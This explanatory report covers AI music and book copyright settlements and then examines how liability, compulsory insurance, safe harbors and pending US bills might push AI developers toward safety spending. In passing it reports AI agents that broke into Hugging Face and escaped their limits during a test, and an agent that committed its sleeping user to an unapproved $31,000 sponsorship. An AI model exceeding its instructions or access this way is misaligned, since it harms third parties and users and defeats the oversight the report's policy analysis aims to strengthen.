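Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two companies announced a subscription service for 2026 that would be trained on licensed music and keep users' songs inside the platform. Udio disabled downloads immediately, then gave angry users 48 hours to retrieve their work. The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) still described the closed platform as a plan in September 2026. In a staff note that month, quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026), Warner's chief executive listed Udio among the partners whose new services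 had not yet launched.

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno promised to build new models on licensed music, retire its existing ones, and let only paying customers download songs.

Suno tightened its download rules in September 2026. Subscribers could previously download as many songs as they liked, but those paying $8 to $10 a month now get 20 downloads, and those paying $24 to $30 get 60, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* says that customers can buy more, and that the limits do not apply to subscribers on the more expensive plan who use its professional editing software. The limits therefore make it more expensive, but not impossible, to flood streaming services with generated songs.

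On September 9, Suno released a family of models called v6. Shulman (2026) wrote in *Introducing v6* that the company had developed them with partners including Warner, BMG and Believe, and would retire all its previous models. Suno's help page now says it has done so. This is the clearest case of a copyright settlement changing a working AI system, because Suno promised a specific change and made it within ten months. However, retiring a model means customers can no longer use it, and does not necessarily mean deleting it.

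What Suno changed in training is less clear. The company has not disclosed which catalogs it used, how much music they contained or how it trained on them (Constantin, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026). Suno's chief executive said that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony and combines licensed music with data on users' preferences (ArtistDirect, *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs Amid Ongoing Copyright*, 2026).

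Universal and Sony, which had not settled with Suno, responded with a new lawsuit alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

In principle, preference data could carry the influence of copied recordings into a new model. Suppose an old model that learned from Universal's recordings produces two songs, and a user picks the better one. If engineers train a new model to make songs like the chosen one, it can pick up some of what the old model learned, even though its training files contain no Universal recordings. A developer could then have licenses for every recording used to train the new model and still benefit from the earlier copying.

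### Courts that reached other answers

Four other cases show how unsettled the law is:

- ***Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025):** Judge Stephanos Bibas in Delaware rejected fair use for a legal search tool trained on a competitor's case summaries. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which heard arguments in December 2025.
- ***Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025):** Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, because the authors had not shown that training on their books hurt sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since AI could flood the market with competing works, and a claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them continued.
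- ***Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025):** Getty dropped its main training claim in London because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court held that an image model that does not store copies of pictures is not an "infringing copy," and Getty obtained permission to appeal.
- ***GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025):** A Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorized German song lyrics and that this counted as copying. The judgment was not final when the court issued it.

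Under the Munich ruling, a model's internal numbers can contain an illegal copy, so a filter that blocks lyrics from reaching users isn't enough. The developer must also prevent memorization, for example by removing repeated texts before training. The London ruling found no such copy in the model, so a developer might avoid liability in Britain by training abroad. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized books but still found that training them was fair use.

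### Is licensing becoming normal?

Suno, Udio and their partners signed their 2025 licensing deals before any American appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Licensing seems increasingly normal in music, but the evidence is weaker for books.

This difference has practical causes. Three companies control most popular recordings, so a developer can license a large share of them in a few negotiations, whereas the Anthropic settlement alone covers hundreds of thousands of books. Generated songs also compete directly with the music they imitate, which makes fair use harder to argue under Chhabria's reasoning. And a developer that wants books can buy and scan them instead of licensing them, a practice Alsup approved.

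Sampling licenses became harder to avoid as more people bought them, but the same may not happen with training licenses. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licenses as harm to authors, while Bibas did count harm to a potential market for training data. If appeals courts agree with Bibas, each new license will help later plaintiffs show that such a market exists.

Licensing favors the owners of large catalogs and the developers that can afford to license them. At $3,000 each, the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded would have cost $21 billion. Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and a valuation of $5.4 billion when it released v6, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). A new competitor would have to pay for music before it had any customers.

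Individual creators are in a weaker position. Warner says its artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno, but Constantin notes that labels began receiving money when v6 launched, while payments to artists depend on a product that does not exist yet. Under the *Bartz* settlement, authors by default split the payment for a traditionally published book equally with their publisher. A textbook authors' group has complained to the judge that the dispute process favors publishers (PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026)). Authors who had not registered their books with the US Copyright Office in time received nothing.

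### How to tell whether training has really changed

A license shows that a developer may use certain works, but not that it has stopped using others. An outside auditor could compare the files used in training, including any data produced by older models, with the company's receipts and licenses. The auditor would need access to the records of the training run, because a list the company prepares afterward could leave out the disputed sources.

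Researchers can also test the models, though less conclusively. Suppose they choose 1,000 books from a pirate library, all of which the developer has neither bought nor licensed, and 1,000 similar books that were never in that library. They give the model the start of an obscure passage from each book. An older model might correctly continue 8 percent of the passages from the pirated books and 3 percent of the others. If a new model scores about 3 percent on both groups, its developer has probably stopped training on the pirated copies. But the developer could instead have trained the model not to recite text, so the test works best alongside an audit.

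To find out whether lawsuits caused the change, researchers would need the same evidence from developers who had not been sued. As with the eye tests in Washington, this comparison would understate the effect if those developers were also reacting to the lawsuits.

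## Could liability steer AI investment toward safety?

Anthropic paid to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and other developers can avoid that expense by buying their books. Supporters of AI liability want developers to pay for injuries and disasters their systems cause, too, so that they will spend money on prevention.

Liability should work reasonably well for common harms that a developer can afford to pay for, but it works badly for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Legal scholars have proposed fixing this with punitive damages, compulsory insurance and legal protection for careful companies, but each requires courts, insurers or regulators to judge risks they have almost no experience with.

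### The case for liability

A company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to spend on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Say a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages over a chatbot's dangerous answers. A first round of safety training costs $10 million and would cut the damages by $30 million, so the developer pays for it. A second round also costs $10 million but would cut them by only another $6 million, so the developer skips it. If the damages equal the harm, these choices are also best for society.

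Liability lets the developer decide which training to pay for. The developer knows its own model better than a judge or regulator does, and it can change its methods in weeks, while a regulator can take years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, spent nearly 14 years on a table saw rule and then abandoned it.

As Trout points out, economists derive this result by assuming that companies are rational and well informed, that markets don't fail, and that courts make everyone pay what the law intends. AI developers don't work under these conditions. They are racing for market share, and some of their founders are overconfident. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can use many of the results for free, so each company has a reason to let another pay for it. A developer may also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster.

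Liability's effect on AI investment depends partly on whether courts apply negligence or strict liability. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing in negligence for the harm that remains, so it has no legal reason to limit how widely it releases a risky model. Under strict liability it pays for that harm too. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil favors strict liability for the most dangerous AI work, partly because a negligence claim usually depends on a precaution that the company skipped. If no known method would have kept a model under control, the victim can't point to a skipped precaution, but strict liability would still give the developer a reason to look for a method that works.

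### A disaster larger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a precaution costing $400 million a year would halve that risk.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
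| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $400 million | $400 million |

The precaution would leave society $100 million better off, but the company would lose $350 million a year on it, so it declines. Being legally liable for the full trillion dollars does not change the company's calculation, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth.

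The precaution would pay for itself only at a company worth at least $800 billion. Google's parent company is worth more than that, so the liability rule would give Google a reason to buy the precaution, but not a smaller rival with an equally dangerous model.

Liability may add even less than the table suggests. If customers and investors would abandon the company after such a disaster, its owners stand to lose the whole $100 billion even without a lawsuit.

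Small companies can reach this limit with ordinary mistakes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) applies the problem to start-ups that sell legal advice written by AI, which can serve thousands of people with very little capital. If a start-up with $5 million in assets gives 10,000 customers the same bad advice, costing each of them $2,000, the harm totals $20 million. The start-up has no financial reason to worry about the last $15 million. Many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service, as Timberline did with its bidding software.

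### Higher damages for near misses

Weil's best-known proposal is for courts to collect some of the damages for an AI disaster before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can afford to compensate, and the incident shows that something much worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

In the example, the company ignores $900 billion of the possible harm, or $900 million a year in expectation. Suppose that the same weakness in the model also causes a minor accident about once every two years. If courts added $1.8 billion in punitive damages each time, the company would expect to pay another $900 million a year. A precaution that halved both the accidents and the chance of disaster would save it $450 million in punitive damages as well as the original $50 million. The total is more than the precaution's $400 million cost,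 so the company would buy it.

OpenAI's agents may have caused an incident of this kind in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The damage was limited, but a more capable group of agents that disregarded its instructions in the same way could do far more harm.

Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil's proposal would have them drop that requirement for these risks. It also conflicts with two Supreme Court rulings. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) held that a jury may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. An extra $1.8 billion on top of a $10 million injury would be 180 times the compensation, and it would be meant to charge the company for harm that other people have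 not yet suffered. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not remove the Court's limits, because they are based on the Constitution.

Judges would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true risk were 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the right surcharge would be $180 million, and expert witnesses' estimates of the risk could easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

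The minor accident and the disaster may also have different remedies. A developer might add a filter that stops the accidents but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The punitive damages would then give it a financial incentive to remove the warning signs. Courts could reduce this danger by reserving punitive damages for incidents that closely resemble the feared disaster, but those are also the rarest, and some disasters may come without warning.

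### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. If an insurer covered the full trillion dollars, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. The precaution would cut the premium to $500 million, saving the developer more than the precaution costs.

No insurer can cover a trillion dollars. The American nuclear industry has one of the most ambitious arrangements for disasters. Each plant buys $500 million of insurance, and all the operators promise to contribute after a serious accident. Together, these provided about $16 billion of cover in 2024. Adding that much to the developer's own $100 billion would raise its yearly saving from $50 million to only $58 million.

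An insurer might still make a developer safer by inspecting it or paying for safety research. Trout argues that this is most likely to work for catastrophes that mostly hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on a company to reduce such risks and its managers are most likely to underestimate them.

Trout doubts that insurers will do this unless the law pushes them. His preferred mandate would require a few leading developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. It would encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Insurers that compete for a handful of customers might lose them by asking too many questions. In a mutual, all the members pay if one of them is careless, so they have a reason to check on each other.

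The mandate would also ban "pure captives," insurers owned entirely by the business they insure. A developer that insured itself through a subsidiary would gain neither outside money nor an outside inspector. Trout thinks a mandate that covered many companies and routine harms, with low limits and few restrictions, would be worse.

Anesthesia insurers learned which precautions to demand from thousands of old malpractice claims. An insurer covering AI catastrophes would have no such claims to study. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance but did not fund his research, looked at cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism for evidence that insurers can price extreme risks. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew a discouraging lesson from cybersecurity in a 2025 paper on the limits of liability and insurance for AI. Legislators might also decide that insurance makes direct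 regulation unnecessary.

Insurance works much better for frequent errors. Amir and colleagues propose that legal-advice companies pay premiums based on their measured performance. If bad advice costs a customer $2,000 and a program gives it to 2 percent of customers, the expected cost is $40 per customer. A company with 10,000 customers would save about $200,000 a year by halving its error rate. The insurer could verify the improvement within months by checking a sample of cases.

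Some insurers have so far moved to exclude AI risks, while others have begun to cover them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than promised. The company Trout works for combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents.

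The amounts of insurance cover are small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03 percent of a trillion-dollar loss.

Insurance exclusions can still help safety. A hospital or bank that loses its cover for AI errors has to pay for the losses itself, so it may demand a safer model or a promise of compensation from the developer. It may also use the model anyway, without either.

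### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a defined standard. It can solve the judgment-proof problem because the incentive to take precautions does not have to come from liability for the disaster itself. Suppose the developer in the example also expected $600 million a year in ordinary claims. If the law canceled those claims for any company that took the $400 million precaution, the developer would take it.

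Under this bargain, people with ordinary claims could no longer recover their losses. A milder version only presumes that a compliant company was careful and lets the victim prove otherwise. Ohio has had a similar rule for data breaches since 2018. A business that follows a recognized cybersecurity framework can cite this as a defense when customers sue it for poor security.

In 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed protecting AI developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models if they volunteered for supervision by government-licensed private bodies. That June, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower proposal, the RISE Act. The bill would protect developers from certain suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish technical information about those products.

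A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. This gives engineers clear instructions, which a jury verdict does not. But a company gains nothing legally by exceeding the standard, and AI changes fast enough to make a standard obsolete within a year. Developers would also lobby over the wording. Under American law, by contrast, a carmaker that meets the federal standard can still be liable. Lawmakers could reduce the problems with a safe harbor by making certificates of compliance expire quickly and withdrawing protection from any company that hid a known danger.

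### Who pays when a company builds on someone else's model

Many businesses buy access to a language model and build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes mathematically how making the company behind the model liable too affects safety spending.

One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. A chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about canceling a booking, which would lose the agency money or damage its reputation. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much training of their own to add before they compete for customers.

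At first only the agencies bear the cost of accidents. The provider still invests in safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But its fees capture only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but they each negotiate separately.

Now the law adds new liability for the provider. Some accident costs fall as the model gets more safety training, and Tsoy calls this part *b*. The rest remain however well the provider trains the model. The incentive to invest is proportional to

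(profit margin before accidents that training can prevent) × *b*

New liability raises *b*, the cost of preventable accidents, but lowers the margin if some accidents are unavoidable. Suppose the margin is 50 cents on each sale and preventable accidents cost 1 cent, so their product is 50. If the new liability adds half a cent of preventable costs and 1 cent of unavoidable costs, the product becomes 49 × 1.5, or 73.5, and safety spending rises. If it instead adds 0.05 cents of preventable costs and 5 cents of unavoidable costs, the product becomes 45 × 1.05, or about 47. Safety spending falls because everyone sells less and each improvement in the model is worth less.

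A third possibility is that the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider. The provider then raises its fee by the amount of liability it has taken over. Safety spending and profits stay the same.

This last result is a reason to doubt laws that only change which company is liable. It applies only when the companies can bargain with each other and someone already pays for the harm. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI through which to bargain over the risk of a break-in, and a pedestrian has no contract with the maker of a driver-assistance system. Making companies liable to such outsiders can add a cost that nobody in the supply chain was paying.

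Tsoy also compares liability with other policies. Higher fines for accidents increase safety spending but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies for safety training increase both spending and profits, at the public's expense. A minimum standard raises spending only if it is stricter than what companies already do, and a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

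The model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. It covers mistakes that become steadily rarer with more training data, which are also the mistakes ordinary liability handles best. It therefore does not lessen the judgment-proof problem.

### Age checks or research on rare failures?

Even if liability increases spending on safety, it may steer the money toward the wrong risks. Suppose better age checks cost the same as the $400 million precaution, and each would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. The harm to teenagers would come in many separate cases whose damages the developer could afford to pay, so the age checks would save it the full $500 million. The precaution would save it only $50 million, even though it would benefit society just as much.

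The changes OpenAI and Character.AI have made while facing injury lawsuits fit this prediction, since they protect identifiable users from harms that people had already sued over. But regulators and journalists were asking for the same changes, and outsiders can see a new parental control more easily than research on controlling future models.

Budgets would be better evidence, but developers rarely publish what they spend on each kind of safety work. In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusual promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It broke up the team responsible for that research in May 2024. No family sued OpenAI over a suicide until more than a year later, so such lawsuits can't explain either decision.

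Hiring offers mixed evidence that liability steers AI investment toward safety. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned both the effect of its models on mental health and their growing ability to find serious security flaws. The lawsuits also concern mental health, but the security concern reflects what the models could do, and OpenAI wanted one person to oversee both.

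Companies' warnings to investors are better evidence about AI's users than about its developers. The Conference Board found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern. Such a warning protects a company from shareholder lawsuits even if its safety spending doesn't change.

Some safety work that reduces liability also helps prevent rarer failures. The same tools can help detect distress in a conversation and attempts to plan an attack, and developers can use good records kept for court to study near misses. The mix of lawsuits is also changing. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in concerns AI agents that escaped their limits, so a large award could make better containment as profitable as better age checks. Liability can encourage work on rare failures once victims of smaller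 versions sue.

### Products, competitors and honest testing

A developer that pays for all the harm its product causes but collects only a small part of the benefit may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. A free medical chatbot might be worth $100 million a year to its users, cause $30 million of harm and earn $20 million from advertising. Under full liability, the developer would lose money and close it, and society would lose $70 million a year. The developer could try charging for it, but the people who most need free advice might be unable to pay.

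Yao (2026) warns in *Acting with AI* that if courts have no consistent way to divide responsibility for what an AI agent does on its own, developers may hold back useful products or move to friendlier jurisdictions. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange meetings, or a chance to speak, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship worth about $31,000. He never approved the payment, and the developer could not have foreseen that particular deal.

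Yao proposes clearer duties. A reasonable agent would check its user's limits, ask before taking an unauthorized step, disclose what it did not know and keep a log. Courts could then use the log to find where the agent departed from its instructions. Research on earlier industries is also somewhat reassuring, since liability tended to increase innovation when companies could respond with safer designs, and drove companies away when they could not.

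Another objection is that liability protects large companies from competition. A $10 million insurance and legal bill is trivial for a company with $100 billion in revenue but equals half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. However, the judgment-proof problem favors start-ups, because one that cannot pay for the harm it causes has an advantage over a rich competitor that can, even if its product is no better. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers from an insurance mandate, as Trout's proposal effectively does by covering only a few major ones. The exemption would be dangerous if a small company could build or run a highly capable model cheaply.

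A harder objection to answer is that liability may discourage developers from testing for dangerous behavior. If they find any, the test results are evidence that they knew about it. A company that finds a flaw, fixes 90 percent of it and documents the rest may look worse to a jury than one that never tested.

Legislators have dealt with this problem in medicine. Most states keep hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors' mistakes out of malpractice trials, so that doctors will speak openly. The same protection for AI tests would encourage candor but keep the best evidence from victims. A compromise would be to protect the evaluators' opinions but leave the raw records available. Another option is to require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Courts can also hold a company liable for dangers it should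 have found, so that it gains less by not looking.

### Proposals in Congress

California's AB 316 already bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted autonomously. The company can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This wording fits the Hugging Face break-in better than the chatbot suicides, in which the people harmed were users. The draft would establish who owes damages, but a developer might still be unable to pay them.

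Other parts of the draft do more about the largest risks. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also include civil penalties. A penalty can apply before anyone is hurt, so it doesn't have to match the harm. In the trillion-dollar example, if regulators always noticed when the company skipped the precaution, a yearly penalty of just over $350 million would be enough to make the company take it. If they noticed half the time, the penalty would have to be about $700 million.

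The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft appeared on October 7, the day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

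Senators from both parties had been discussing liability since September. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the senators might make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles negligence law, but the government would assess the company's care before an accident, when the company could still prevent it.

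Some senators want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on those who make or use advanced models, hoping to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal liability could reach managers who have little to fear from their company's bankruptcy. It could also make them more reluctant to document known risks.

The negotiators' draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. But in June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed to stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). By December,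 none of the three main frontier bills would override stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised version.

Most American injury law is state law, so the effect of any federal override of state law would depend heavily on its exact wording. A ban on state laws that target AI development might spare the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products, which apply to every industry. An earlier federal law on car safety left injury lawsuits in place, while one on medical devices blocked many of them.
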